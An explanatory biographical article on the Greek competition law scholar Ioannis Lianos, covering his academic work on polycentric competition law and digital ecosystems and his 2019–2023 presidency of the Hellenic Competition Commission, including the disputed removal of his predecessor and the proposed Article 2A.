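# Ioannis Lianos: competition law scholar, head of Greece's competition authority, and writer on digital markets and AI

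## Education, academic career and main books

Ioannis Lianos is a Greek scholar of competition (antitrust) law. He holds the chair of Global Competition Law and Public Policy at University College London (UCL), and he headed the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC), Greece's independent competition authority, from 2019 until around New Year 2024. Other scholars associate him most with polycentric competition law, his proposal that competition law should serve several social values, not only the interests of consumers. More recently he has written about AI markets.

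Competition lawyers interested in AI are concerned with who controls the chips, cloud computing, data and models, and on what terms everybody else can get them, and much less with whether a model behaves well. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries where competition authorities share their experience, held a session on the subject at its 2026 Competition Open Day because of the concentration of data and computing power and the growing role of partnerships between firms. Lianos writes about the kind of dependence that arises when, for instance, a start-up that sells a legal research tool rents both its model and its computers from a company with a rival tool.

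### What competition law forbids

*Ioannis Lianos*, a College of Europe staff profile, describes a course centred on the two treaty articles and one regulation that form the core of EU competition law. Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition, especially cartels. Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position, such as selling below cost to drive out a rival. The Merger Regulation lets the European Commission block harmful mergers.

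All three rest on the idea of market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many sales that the change is unprofitable. For example, a firm that sells nine units at €100 each, at a cost of €60 a unit, makes a profit of €360. It would make the same profit selling eight units at €105, so it gains from the higher price if it loses fewer than one in nine sales.

To measure this power, lawyers first define the relevant market, which is the range of products and the area within which buyers can readily switch. They usually imagine a single seller of all those products making a lasting price increase of five to ten per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would leave, the market is too narrow, and they add the next closest substitute. A firm is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely without regard to rivals and customers.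 In the EU, a firm may lawfully be dominant but may not abuse that position.

What counts as abuse depends on what one thinks the law is for. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. The HCC still explains the harm from abuse of dominance as higher prices and lower quality, as the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported in *Επιτροπή Ανταγωνισμού* (2026). Robert Bork, the American scholar who did most to establish the standard, wrote in 1978 of antitrust's purpose that "everything else follows from the answer we give". Mongouachon (2017), in *Le droit européen de la concurrence*, cites Bork's line and finds no clear answer in the EU treaties, which set full employment, competitiveness and the environment beside the internal market. American courts can treat the question as more or less settled, but it is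 still open in Europe, and Lianos has spent much of his career arguing about it.

### Law and sociology

Lianos trained in both law and sociology, according to *Ioannis Lianos*, his author profile at Competition Policy International, a publisher of antitrust commentary. Many competition lawyers learn economics because courts expect it. Sociology raises questions about who produces that economics, who pays for it, and how one version comes to be accepted as sound.

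Lianos pursued those questions in "Judging Economists", the project he took to New York University (NYU) as a visiting fellow in 2008. The Jean Monnet Program's *Ioannis Lianos* describes it as an attempt to explain why legal systems use economic analysis in markedly different ways, although the economics is much the same everywhere. He proposed three explanations. The first was that court procedures differ. British and American courts have traditionally let each side bring its own expert and relied on the contest between them, while French and German courts have looked for a neutral, court-appointed expert. The second was that judges and experts may see their own jobs differently from country to country. The third was that schools of economic thought are social networks, with power relations that affect whose views a court hears.

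The last of these led him to observe that the leading expert witnesses in competition economics are academics who also take part in its theoretical debates, whereas in other disciplines the forensic scientists who testify and the researchers who publish belong to separate communities. A market for testimony may therefore pull research towards questions that litigants will pay to have answered, and he listed "the monopoly of a particular school of economics in the marketplace of ideas" among its possible harms.

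This was a hypothesis at the start of a project, and it is hard to test because an article looks the same whether an economist took up the topic because a client was paying or because it mattered. Still, it makes Lianos's later work easier to understand. If a standard succeeded partly because of networks and fees, its dominance in the courts is weaker evidence that it is right, and proposing another one looks less eccentric.

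In his other early project, funded by the *Modern Law Review*, Lianos led research that used legal, economic and sociological understandings of trust to explain why European countries had harmonised their rules for some service trades but resisted doing so for others.

### Academic posts

Before and alongside his teaching, Lianos gained experience at the European Court of Justice and in the New York office of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law. He also qualified as an advocate at the Athens and Paris bars.

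Lianos probably joined UCL in 2005, the year given by the Competition Appeal Tribunal and Competition Policy International. *Ioannis Lianos*, a staff page from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, gives September 2005, but the Jean Monnet Program lists him as a lecturer in EU law at UCL since 2004. He became a professor in 2014 and still holds the same title.

Lianos was executive director of UCL's Jevons Institute of Competition Law and Economics before he founded the university's Centre for Law, Economics and Society. The centre supports research that treats markets as social institutions as well as mechanisms for setting prices. It also issues working papers, in which he and others have tried out ideas before publishing them as articles or books. ProMarket's *Ioannis Lianos* now describes him as the centre's co-director.

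From 2012 he spent long periods in continental Europe. *Ioannis Lianos*, a biography from the European University Institute in Florence, has the fullest record of them. He held the Gutenberg research chair at the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained France's senior civil servants, from 2012 to 2014. He then held an Alexander von Humboldt fellowship at the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, until 2016. In 2018 and 2019 he held the Vincent Wright chair at Sciences Po in Paris. From 2014 to 2019 he was also academic head of a Moscow-based project on competition law in the BRICS countries.

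The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded him a Philip Leverhulme Prize in 2012. He co-edited the *Yearbook of European Law* from 2015 to 2019 and the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* from 2017 to 2024. He has also run book series on global competition law, first with Stanford University Press and since 2018 with Cambridge.

Lianos has advised institutes on different sides of the antitrust debate. He sat on the advisory board of the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, and in 2014 joined that of the Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University, whose scholars mostly defend the consumer welfare standard. He has also advised governments and companies on competition law, and so took part in the market for expertise that he had set out to study.

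Since 2024 Lianos has been an ordinary member of the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that hears appeals against decisions of the competition authority and claims for damages by firms and consumers. The tribunal still listed him as an ordinary member in August 2026. A legally qualified chair normally sits with two ordinary members, who may be economists, accountants or lawyers. In "Judging Economists", he had proposed comparing specialised courts, of which the tribunal is one, with other ways of narrowing the gap in knowledge between judges and economic experts.

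In the slides for a talk in Washington on 6 February 2026, *Ecosystem Competition* (2026), Lianos gave his affiliation as "UCL & NYU" and noted that his views were personal and did not represent the tribunal. He was visiting NYU to teach. NYU Law's *Spring 2026 New Course Offerings* (2025) included his seminar on competition law, digital regulation and the intangible economy (the part of the economy that runs on data, software and ideas). NYU Law's *Global Faculty* for 2026–27 does not list him, and UCL remains his home institution.

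### Books he wrote

Lianos's *La transformation du droit de la concurrence* (2007) examines how competition law changed once lawyers and judges began to use economic reasoning. It has 1,698 pages, including more than fifty of bibliography, and an introduction by the jurist Robert Kovar. The French Academy of Moral and Political Sciences had already awarded the work its Émile Girardeau prize in 2005. The European Commission was then moving from rules that prohibited certain contracts because of their form towards assessing their economic effects, so Lianos was describing a change still under way.

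Lianos wrote his book on damages with the economist Peter Davis and the lawyer Paolisa Nebbia. ASCOLA's *Ioannis Lianos* lists it as *Damages Actions for Competition Law Infringements* (2015). It covers what the victims of a cartel can recover and how a court should calculate it. If a manufacturer bought 1,000 tonnes at €110 when competition would have kept the price at €100, it overpaid by €10,000. Nobody observed the €100 price, so an expert has to estimate it from other periods, other markets or a model. The manufacturer may also have recovered €6,000 of the loss by charging its own customers more, in which case much of the claim belongs to them. US federal law mostly avoids this problem by letting only the direct buyer sue for damages, while EU law lets anyone along the chain claim for their own loss. The European Commission had already invited Lianos to contribute to its draft guidelines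 on quantifying such harm.

Lianos wrote the textbook *Competition Law* (2019) to help students learn the rules and the economics behind them together, without taking either on trust. His co-authors were Valentine Korah, an emeritus professor at UCL, and Paolo Siciliani, a competition expert at the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, as The Portobello Bookshop's *Valentine Korah* describes them. The book combines extracts from judgments with analysis, which suits Lianos's view of the subject because readers can compare a judgment with the theory and see how much of the theory the court used.

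### Books he edited

Lianos's edited volumes cover a wider range of subjects. Because they have many contributors, they are poor evidence of his own views, but they do show which subjects he thought competition lawyers were neglecting. Two of the earlier ones, *Competition Law and Development* (2013) and *Competition and the State* (2014), deal with poorer economies and with governments that themselves restrict competition. Neither subject fits easily into a theory built around private firms in rich countries.

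*Brands, Competition and IP Law* (2015), which he edited with Deven Desai and Spencer Weber Waller, examines whether a strong brand gives its owner market power. Trademark law treats a brand mainly as a label that identifies who made a product. But if buyers will pay much more for one label than for a nearly identical product without it, the owner has some freedom over price. It is less clear whether this should concern competition lawyers, because buyers may be paying for reliability or something else they value.

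*Regulating Blockchain* (2019), with Philipp Hacker, Georgios Dimitropoulos and Stefan Eich, examines a technology in which many computers keep a shared record and no single firm needs to be in charge. Because most regulation needs a person or organization to apply to, the book considers what the law can regulate when a system is designed to work without an operator, and whether such systems really have none.

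*Reconciling Efficiency and Equity* (2019), with Damien Gerard, is closest to the argument Lianos would make his own. It examines whether competition law should consider who gains and who loses. Fossier and Leveque explain that economic analysis in principle does not, because it treats a mere transfer of wealth as neither harmful nor beneficial. Suppose a merger makes buyers pay €10 million more for the same goods and saves the merged firm €12 million in costs. Measured by total welfare, society is €12 million better off, because the €10 million only changes hands. Under the orthodox consumer welfare standard, the merger is harmful because buyers pay more. That standard therefore already takes a side on distribution, which makes it difficult to argue that equity has no place in competition law.

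The usual reply is that taxes and benefits redistribute more accurately and at lower cost. Competition law is imprecise for this purpose, since the consumers it protects include wealthy people and the shareholders of the companies it restrains include pension funds. This is a strong argument against using merger control to fix inequality in general. It is weaker where the competition problem harms people with little money, as with bread or medicines, and no government is going to compensate them through the tax system.

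The last of these volumes is *Global Food Value Chains and Competition Law*, which Lianos edited with Alexey Ivanov and Dennis Davis. It came out in 2022, while he was running the Greek authority. ASCOLA lists it with the two halves of the title reversed. A value chain is the series of steps from seed and fertiliser through farm, trader and processor to the supermarket shelf. Competition authorities normally examine one relevant market at a time, and at each step they may find several competing firms and little cause for concern. The book examines whether that method misses the power of a company that can dictate terms to firms at the steps above and below its own, and so take most of what the whole chain earns.

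## From BRICS research to a theory of digital ecosystems

### The BRICS Competition Centre

The volume on food value chains followed a report of the same name that Lianos oversaw in Moscow. He had worked at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development since its founding in 2014 and was its academic director, according to HSE University's *Ioannis Lianos to Head Greek Antitrust Authority*. He also helped launch the university's BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre, which studies competition policy in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

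The institute worked closely with the Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS), the Russian government agency that enforces competition law. The institute's director, Alexey Ivanov, credits this work with leading to the five countries' first agreement on antitrust cooperation, which they signed in 2016. Cooperation matters to them because a global company can often ignore one middle-sized authority that objects to a merger, but would find it harder to ignore five.

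Ivanov and Lianos then edited a report on digital markets, which they presented at a BRICS conference in September 2019. The BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre's *Digital Era Competition* lists 37 contributors and explains that earlier reports on the subject had neglected emerging economies, although the BRICS made up a third of the world economy. Ivanov summarised the advice in FAS's *Regulators Should Limit Economic Power of Digital Platforms More Actively*, saying that authorities should restrain platforms from buying competitors and moving into adjacent markets, and should make the platforms more open. The Chicago economist Luigi Zingales praised the work and said he expected it to produce specific proposals for joint action, for example on global mergers.

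Lianos and Ivanov kept working together after Lianos's Moscow post ended. Ivanov said in 2019 that their work would continue "in new formats", and their book on food came out in 2022.

### Polycentric competition law

The digital report treated inequality as a problem for competition authorities, whereas the consumer welfare standard gives them little reason to look at it. Lianos had already defended a wider remit in a 2018 article, *Polycentric Competition Law*. Lianos (2023), in *Value extraction and institutions in digital capitalism*, supplies much of the reasoning, which comes down to something like this:

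1. Powerful firms affect people as workers, suppliers and citizens as well as buyers, and much of the effect never shows up in a price.
2. The consumer welfare standard assumes a "representative consumer", although real consumers differ greatly in wealth and taste, and it leaves out everyone else.
3. Governments treat compensation for the losers, through taxes and benefits, as an afterthought.
4. Competition authorities can change how firms use their power.
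5. Therefore competition law should serve several social values, in combination with other kinds of regulation.

His argument depends mostly on the premise about compensation, because he uses it to answer the usual objection that redistribution belongs in the tax system.

Lianos also doubts that current prices reveal much about power in digital markets. He argues that investors value platforms for the profits they expect once those platforms control bottlenecks such as app stores and cloud computing. A company might therefore charge little or nothing for years while it builds its position. This is plausible, but a high share price is weak evidence of it, since investors also pay for expected innovation.

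The consumer welfare standard is attractive mainly because it gives judges a fairly clear test and officials less discretion. Suppose a merger of two bakeries would raise bread prices by two per cent and cut their emissions by a tenth. The authority would block it under the consumer welfare standard, but under a polycentric approach it would have to weigh the lower emissions against the higher price, and two honest officials may well disagree about the answer. The bakeries cannot easily predict the result, and a minister who wants a particular outcome has more arguments to choose from.

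Lianos accepts much of this. In ProMarket, he grants that pursuing several, sometimes conflicting, objectives could make decisions more complex and less predictable, and that authorities would need new methods for weighing them. He also thinks that businesses can get clearer guidance from well-defined rules and presumptions, which treat certain conduct as harmful unless the firm shows otherwise. That would help the bakeries, which mainly need to know the rule, but whoever drafts it would still have to decide how much value to place on air quality.

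He has looked for methods in complexity science and sociology. In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems* (2024), he credits the orthodox economic framework with simplicity and empirical relevance, and admits that no serious systematic alternative has emerged. Complexity economists study economies in which feedback prevents equilibrium. For example, more users attract more developers, who attract more users. Lianos thinks these economists neglect laws and other institutions, so he adds the word "social" to their phrase "complex adaptive systems". From sociology he takes the idea that firms deal with and depend on each other directly, as well as responding to prices. He describes competition as rivalry in front of an audience, which may consist of investors or workers as well as customers. This describes start-ups' behaviour more fully, but it does not yet give a competition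 authority anything as usable as an estimated price increase.

### Draghi and industrial policy

Lianos found partial support in a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which called for changes to competition policy. Draghi proposed, for instance, that a separate body assess the effect of mergers on security and resilience in certain sectors, and that the European Commission take its view into account as an extra public interest criterion. Lianos calls this a "weak" polycentric approach, because Draghi values competition mainly for economic reasons. A "strong" one would also give weight to moral and political reasons.

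The weak version may not help Lianos much, because an orthodox economist could agree that innovation and resilience matter for productivity without accepting that competition law should pursue equality. The legal scholar Nicolas Petit reads the same report as a call for less hostility to business consolidation where it brings demonstrable efficiencies.

In a second article, Lianos complains that Draghi still thinks of the economy in terms of large, integrated corporations and overlooks the looser groups of firms that now organise much of it. He also disputes the trade-off Draghi sees between strict privacy law and digital growth. South Korea adopted a strict data protection law in 2011 and has a thriving digital economy. Its example can show that the two are compatible, but the country also had an active industrial policy and conglomerates that could finance innovation internally, so it is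 hard to tell how much, if at all, the privacy law slowed digital growth.

Lianos also co-wrote an empirical study of the possible conflict between goals. In *Data Suggests Not All Industrial Policy Sacrifices Competition by Design*, Boulieris, Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues (2025) used large language models to analyse 2,500 entries in a database of government support for industry, covering 76 jurisdictions. They sorted the policies by aim (national development, national security and economic supremacy, or global goals such as sustainable development) and scored them against 15 benchmarks, such as whether a policy raises the cost of entry.

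Policies with global goals generally scored as friendlier to competition. They made up 48% of the EU's policies, while policies aimed at security and supremacy made up 70% of China's. Whatever their aim, policies tended to help competition when they covered many firms or attached conditions to the money, and to harm it when they favoured incumbents and established technologies. Policies with import measures were 5.5 times more likely to benefit an incumbent. The scores describe how governments designed their policies, not whether markets became more competitive afterwards. They suggest that an authority with several goals need not always sacrifice one of them.

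### What counts as an ecosystem

Lianos uses the word "ecosystems" for the looser groups that he accuses Draghi of overlooking. By his count, which he presented in a February 2026 debate with the economist Fiona Scott Morton, the word appears 421 times in the BRICS digital report, 105 times in a report for the European Commission, 98 in one from the US House of Representatives, 30 in one from the Stigler Committee in Chicago and 15 in the UK's Furman report. These figures are not adjusted for the length of the reports, and they don't separate worked-out uses of the concept from figures of speech. Lianos also co-edited the BRICS report. Its sections on competition between and within ecosystems are better evidence that its contributors took the idea seriously.

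He developed the idea with Michael Jacobides, a scholar of business strategy. Jacobides and Lianos (2021), in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*, argued that firms now often compete on the field of an ecosystem of complementary products, while competition lawyers still look for a single product market. Lianos's most exact definition came later, with two contributors to the BRICS report. Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt (2026), in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, require four features:

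- **Independent members.** Several participants keep control of their own decisions and assets. The developer of an app on Google Play, for example, largely decides on its design and updates.
- **Special complementarity.** Either one product cannot work without the other, as an app needs an operating system, or doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other, which economists call supermodularity. The fit must also be non-generic, meaning that the members have to adapt to each other. Petrol and tyres are complements, but a motorist can buy each from anyone.
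- **Modularity.** Members contribute separate parts, which connect under controlled conditions.
- **Governance.** Common rules settle who may join, who does what and who gets what.

One firm, called the orchestrator, usually sets those rules, and the firms whose products add value under them are called complementors. In the iPhone's ecosystem, Apple is the orchestrator and an independent app developer is a complementor.

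Ecosystems differ from ordinary markets, in which sellers offer substitutes and coordinate mainly through prices. A platform, such as an app store, is the infrastructure through which participants connect, so it is usually only part of an ecosystem. In a typical supply chain, a manufacturer buys components and sells the finished product, whereas in a phone ecosystem users choose their own apps.

A company's own phone, watch and laptop would not qualify as an ecosystem either, because they have no independent members. Other people do use the word for such a group of products. At an OECD (2020) hearing, the economist Amelia Fletcher distinguished "multi-actor" ecosystems, which are communities of independent parties, from "multi-product" ones. Some disagreements about ecosystems may come from confusing the two.

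### Who gets the extra value

As an illustration, suppose buyers would pay 10 for a sports watch alone, 10 for a training app alone and 30 for the two working together. The combination creates a surplus of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, which Lianos and his co-authors call the "ecosystem glue". The combination is also supermodular, since the app adds 20 to the value of the watch but is worth only 10 without it.

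If the two firms bargain as equals, each might take 15. But if the watch maker can choose among several equally good apps, an app maker will accept little more than the 10 it could earn alone, and the watch maker keeps almost 20. If the app maker comes to rely on the watch for nearly all its customers and would earn only 2 without it, the watch maker could offer it 3 and keep 27. Buyers pay 30 in every case, so an authority that looked only at the price would find no difference.

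It might still have a reason to intervene. Suppose the app maker must first spend 4 to make its app compatible. The combination is worthwhile, because 30 − 4 is more than the 20 the products are worth apart. But if the app maker expects to end up with 10, it will have only 6 after that cost, so it does better by staying out, and buyers never get the better product.

The orchestrator can also argue that without its rules and technical work, there might be no extra 10 to divide. Lianos and his co-authors criticise a "natural order rhetoric", in which the orchestrator's control is the efficient arrangement and regulators should keep out. Its supporters draw on a traditional argument from the economics of the firm, that the parties to an internal dispute know more about it than a court could easily find out. The three authors are closer to a rival "power rhetoric", in which control is a way of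 taking a larger share. But they consider it reductionist on its own, because ecosystems need private rules to work, and they recommend combining private and public governance.

### Competition and power within ecosystems

Lianos distinguishes three kinds of competition, using games consoles as his example. PlayStation's ecosystem competes with Xbox's. Within PlayStation's ecosystem, studios compete to sell similar games. A studio also competes with Sony, the ecosystem's orchestrator, although their products are complements, because both want a larger share of the value they create together and because the studio may one day develop something that threatens Sony's position. Competition lawyers are used to the first two kinds but find the third harder to see, because they normally start by looking for substitutes.

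Sony may hold several kinds of power in that struggle. *A Coat of Many Colours* (Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski, 2022) sets out concepts of power that reach beyond a single market. *Digital Ecosystems and Competition Law* (Lianos, 2024) presents a version with seven types and notes whether competition law has a standard metric or model for each.

| Type of power | Where it comes from | Standard metric or model? |
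|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The other side has no reasonable alternative | No |
| Process-based | Credible sanctions that would reduce another firm's gains | Yes |
| Market power | The structure of a market, which lets a firm affect prices or output | Yes |
| Bottleneck | Control of something others need, or high costs of switching | Yes |
| Differential dependency | One partner needs the other more than the other needs it | No |
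| Panopticon | A central position from which a firm can collect valuable information | No |
| Architectural | The ability to influence how a whole industry is organised | No |

A marketplace that can see every seller's orders has panopticon power, and it could use that information to copy the best-selling products. A company has architectural power if, for example, it can set the technical standard that everyone else must build on.

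Four of the seven have no standard metric, which is a drawback in a theory meant for use in court. Lianos explains that coercion is too broad or too subjective to measure, but he and Carballa-Smichowski proposed metrics for two of the others, panopticon power and differential dependency. They tested the differential dependency metric and reported that it could make authorities less likely to find dominance where there is none or to miss it where it exists.

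Network analysis offers other possible measures, such as how many connections a firm has or how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Lianos illustrates this with a map of sales between Greek pasta suppliers and supermarkets in 2019. If ten suppliers can reach shoppers only through one supermarket chain, that chain will score highly. But a parcel company may also lie between thousands of firms and have little power over them, if they can easily switch to another. An authority could use these measures to decide which firms to examine, but it would still need evidence that a firm has power.

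### American Express and Google Android

Two well-known cases show how much the concept can affect the outcome. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered contract terms that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. The Court put shops and cardholders in a single market, because each card transaction needs both, and required proof of net harm across the two sides. Under that test, a case would probably fail if shops paid $5 million more in fees and cardholders received $5 million more in rewards. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that services to shops and services to cardholders are complements, like petrol and tyres, and belong in separate markets.

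Lianos reads the ruling as concerned with competition between ecosystems. His approach would focus on how the card company and the shops divide the value of a sale inside one. But it is doubtful that they meet his own definition of an ecosystem, because a shop can use the same terminal for every card, so the complementarity looks fairly generic. Breyer also addressed the shops' complaint with ordinary market definition. An American court later reasoned similarly about Google's advertising exchange, holding that a product which specialist firms can sustainably sell to one side of an industry belongs in its own market.

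The concept fits *Google Android* better, because phone makers and app developers are independent but adapt their products to Android, and Google sets many of the rules. In its 2022 judgment, the EU's General Court recognised that the markets within a digital ecosystem may overlap or be connected, and that judges may need to examine competitive pressure at several levels and from several directions. The court used the concept to assess Google's position but still worked with relevant markets. Lianos goes further in his 2026 slides, describing market definition as "not necessary" if the focus is on power or anticompetitive effects.

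Google also relied on the ecosystem in its defence, arguing that it had to restrict incompatible versions of Android because fragmentation would threaten the whole system. The court replied that Android had grown extremely fast since the early 2010s, so it was implausible that the threat to its survival had lasted throughout. So orchestrators can use the concept as well as their critics can, and a court then needs evidence about what the ecosystem requires.

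### Is the concept too vague?

In *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, the American law professor Christopher Yoo (2025) doubts that the concept adds anything to existing law. He points out that lawyers already have principles for aftermarkets (such as ink for a particular printer), bundles and vertical integration. In its 2024 notice on market definition, the European Commission says it may treat ecosystems much like aftermarkets or bundles, and lists further factors, such as network effects, without explaining how to weigh them. Yoo fears that "ecosystem" will become a label for any large technology company.

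Lianos and his co-authors concede that "ecosystem" entered the debate as a metaphor used inconsistently, and their definition in effect answers Yoo. An ecosystem needs independent members, whereas vertical integration brings activities under one owner. It can also exist without bundling, which is a way of selling products together. The definition seems to explain well what an ecosystem is, but it is less help to a judge deciding when an orchestrator has taken too much, because it does not distinguish a hard bargain from an abuse. Régibeau and Rockett (2024), in *Competition policy for conglomerates, platforms, and eco-systems*, also regard ecosystems as distinct from other industrial structures, but note that economists have not agreed on a definition.

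Yoo also objects that the approach could punish success. When discussing a proposed Greek law, Jacobides and Lianos look at whether a firm has a central position in an ecosystem of "paramount importance". A firm may have reached that position by making a better product, and if success brings liability, others will invest less. Courts can reduce this danger by condemning particular conduct, as the General Court did with Google's contract terms.

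Yoo adds that giving complementors access to an existing platform may entrench it, because unhappy complementors are the natural backers of a new one. He accepts that access might make sense where a new platform is not feasible. His own examples leave some doubt about whether a new phone platform is feasible. Samsung gave up on its rival to Android for phones, and Huawei needed more than a decade and several false starts to launch one. Yoo suggests that Google may have solved problems that others could not, but the same history could mean that complementors would wait a very long time for an alternative.

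## President of the Hellenic Competition Commission, 2019 to 2023

### A disputed vacancy

The Greek government chose Lianos to run the HCC in 2019, which gave him the chance to put some of these ideas into practice. He arrived during a dispute about the authority's independence.

That July, Kyriakos Mitsotakis's centre-right New Democracy party had defeated the left-wing Syriza government of Alexis Tsipras. Vassiliki Thanou had become head of the HCC shortly before the election. She was a former president of Greece's Supreme Court but had also been Tsipras's legal adviser, and Mitsotakis vowed to remove her, according to Competition Policy International's *Greece ousted competition chief contest her dismissal*.

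Parliament soon passed a law that barred people from the HCC for five years after working in the political office of the prime minister or a minister. The law also applied to sitting members. Competition Policy International reported that the development minister then signed the removal of four members, including Thanou and her deputy, Anna Nakou.

The government's plan to propose Lianos became public on 22 August in Naftemporiki's *London-based professor to be proposed by gov't for president of competition com't* (2019). According to Greek Reporter, Mitsotakis said he was restoring the authority's independence by choosing experts "without any involvement in politics". Lianos later told Nick Shaxson of the Balanced Economy Project, an anti-monopoly group, that he had never had a political affiliation in Greece and had hoped to be an ordinary member, not the president.

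According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Lianos was president from September 2019 to December 2023. Shaxson's introduction gives November 2019 as the start, but it also describes the HCC's raids on Greek banks that November as coming two months after he took over, so September is almost certainly right.

### Did the law protect the authority or weaken it?

Thanou and Nakou took their case to the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. Yaïche (2019), in *Greece's former competition chief Thanou loses appeal against dismissal*, reported a defeat for Thanou on 3 September 2019, but the court had only refused to suspend the removals at that stage. It upheld them in 2021. Sofia Georga's University of Athens thesis, *Οι εγγυήσεις ανεξαρτησίας των διοικήσεων των ανεξάρτητων αρχών* (2022), explains how the judges divided.

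The majority held that a recent political job gives people reasonable grounds to doubt an official's impartiality. They thought it would be paradoxical to adopt a rule for that reason and then leave in place the people it described. They also held that the Constitution guarantees a fixed term only to members of the independent authorities it establishes itself. The HCC was not one of these, because an ordinary statute established it.

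Five judges dissented. They thought that members are independent because nobody can cut their terms short, and that if a parliamentary majority can add new disqualifications mid-term, it can make the authority depend on who won the last election. They relied on a 2018 EU directive known as ECN+, which requires countries to set the grounds for dismissal in advance.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had declined to intervene. In her reply to a Syriza member of the European Parliament, *Απάντηση της κας Vestager εξ ονόματος της Ευρωπαϊκής Επιτροπής* (2019), she pointed out that countries may set stricter conditions for appointment than the directive does, and had until February 2021 to put it into national law. Her reply left open whether the removals would have been lawful after the deadline.

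A cooling-off period is a reasonable safeguard, but the government could have applied it only to future appointments, without removing anyone. The dissenters' worry is hard to dismiss, because a later government could use the same method to remove a board it disliked. It might, for example, bar anyone who had recently advised companies, which also sounds like a rule about impartiality.

Lianos seems to have thought the HCC needed stronger protection. He told Shaxson that it had tried to set up a committee of independent experts, chosen by the European Commission and bodies such as the central bank, to oversee nominations. He also described a minimum budget for the HCC, set as a share of GDP, so that ministers could not punish it by cutting its funding.

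### Clearing the backlog

When Lianos arrived, the HCC's average case was about eight years old, and some had been open for almost twenty. Delays that long do little to deter cartels. He assigned a group of staff to work only on the backlog. In July 2021 he told Elisa Ramundo of Competition Policy International that the group had finished more than 130 cases and brought the average age below two years in about twelve months.

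In his farewell address, which To Vima reported, Lianos said that when he arrived, the HCC was working on cases from 1996, and that in his last month it was working on one from 2019. He said it had issued more than 40 decisions a year in 2021 and 2022 and 33 in 2023, compared with an earlier average of about 20 to 25.

These are Lianos's own figures, and they are better evidence of speed than of results. An authority can reduce the average age of its cases by deciding them or by dropping them, and he said that only some of the 130 went on to the board. A routine merger clearance also counts the same as a ruling against a cartel in a total of decisions. The Hellenic Competition Commission reported that in 2020 it carried out over 40% more on-site inspections than in 2019 and sent companies over 1,800% more questionnaires, which are only the start of an investigation.

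He also reorganised the staff, moving lawyers and economists from separate directorates into mixed teams that each covered part of the economy. This fits the complaint in "Judging Economists" that the two professions often fail to understand each other.

### Banks and builders

In November 2019 the HCC began investigating the country's biggest banks and their trade association, which it had left alone for many years. It started with dawn raids, which are surprise inspections of company premises, and Lianos sent almost all his staff. Officials then had so much data to search that they worked with the criminal police's computer forensics unit and invested in AI tools. By 2021 the Greek media were asking why there was still no case. Lianos answered that cases like this take three to five years and that defence lawyers were raising new legal questions.

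On 8 January 2021 the HCC also opened a "regulatory intervention" in the construction industry. Under Greek law, this procedure examines how a whole sector works and can end in remedies without fines, like a British market investigation. The authority had last used it in 2009. Lianos revived it for construction and for newspaper distribution, where one company had a near-monopoly and publishers were among its shareholders.

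In construction, the commission was concerned about common ownership, because one investor had acquired shares in the two biggest Greek builders. Suppose a fund owns 20% of each of two firms. One expects to earn €15 million on a motorway contract, but the other wins it with a lower bid and earns €10 million. The fund gains €2 million from the winner but misses out on €3 million from the loser, so it would prefer them to compete less. It might also pass information between them. Economists disagree about how often such shareholders reduce competition, and Lianos thought this was probably the first European case to rely on their research.

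The decision came in April 2025, more than a year after he had left. According to Proto Thema's *Competition Commission decision on the construction sector* (2025), the investment company Reggeborgh's representatives on the management bodies of GEK TERNA, a builder Reggeborgh does not control, must not join discussions of confidential information about the builder's commercial policy or learn that information in any other way. This addresses the second danger but mostly not the first, since a fund that keeps its shares still loses money when one of its companies undercuts the other.

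Lianos's ideas led to a remedy, but it was modest and took over four years. Much the same criticism applies to his record as a whole. With a staff he called limited, he finished a supermarket inquiry that had begun years before he arrived and started others into online shopping, health insurance and waste management. He left some of the work to his successor, Irene Sharpe, including cases on land-surveying tenders and ophthalmic products, according to To Vima.

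### Article 2A, the ecosystem provision

In August 2021 Lianos and his colleagues on a law reform committee proposed adding Article 2A, on the abuse of power in an ecosystem, to Greece's competition act. It would accompany Article 2, the national version of the EU ban on abuse of dominance. Lianos described Article 2A as the first such provision in the world.

He wanted it partly because of a gap in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law, then still a proposal, that places advance obligations on the largest digital platforms. The DMA would apply to companies like Google. Greece also has platforms in tourism, banking and farming that matter a great deal locally but are too small for the DMA, and they may not be dominant in any single market. In his 2026 slides, Lianos sets out the elements of the test, which would work roughly like this:

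1. The authority identifies an ecosystem, meaning a set of interconnected and interdependent economic activities, or a platform that connects different firms. The whole must be worth more than its parts.
2. It considers whether the ecosystem is structurally important. The main sign is that other firms' business would suffer substantially if they did not take part. Economic power, market share and access to users and data also count.
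3. The firm can rebut the presumption of importance by showing that at least four independent and viable alternatives exist.
4. The authority looks for a position of power within the ecosystem, such as control of necessary infrastructure, the ability to set the rules, or users with nowhere else to go.
5. It then has to prove that the firm abused this power, as it would with dominance.

A booking site that also handles payments and reviews for hotels on the Greek islands would probably count as structurally important if a hotel that left it would lose a third of its guests. The site's owner could answer by naming four rival sites. But if two of these belonged to one company, there would be only three independent alternatives, and the presumption would stand.

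The number four gives firms more certainty than most of the test, and it partly answers the complaint that ecosystem power is too vague to use in court. It is also somewhat arbitrary, since three strong rivals may protect hotels better than four weak ones, and the two sides in a case would argue about what counts as "viable".

The government dropped the article. Lianos blames opposition from the "telecom oligopoly" and business interests. The threshold may help explain the telecoms companies' opposition, because Greece has only three mobile network operators, so none of them could have cited four rival networks. The HCC does not enforce competition law in telecoms, but the regulator that does could presumably have used the new article.

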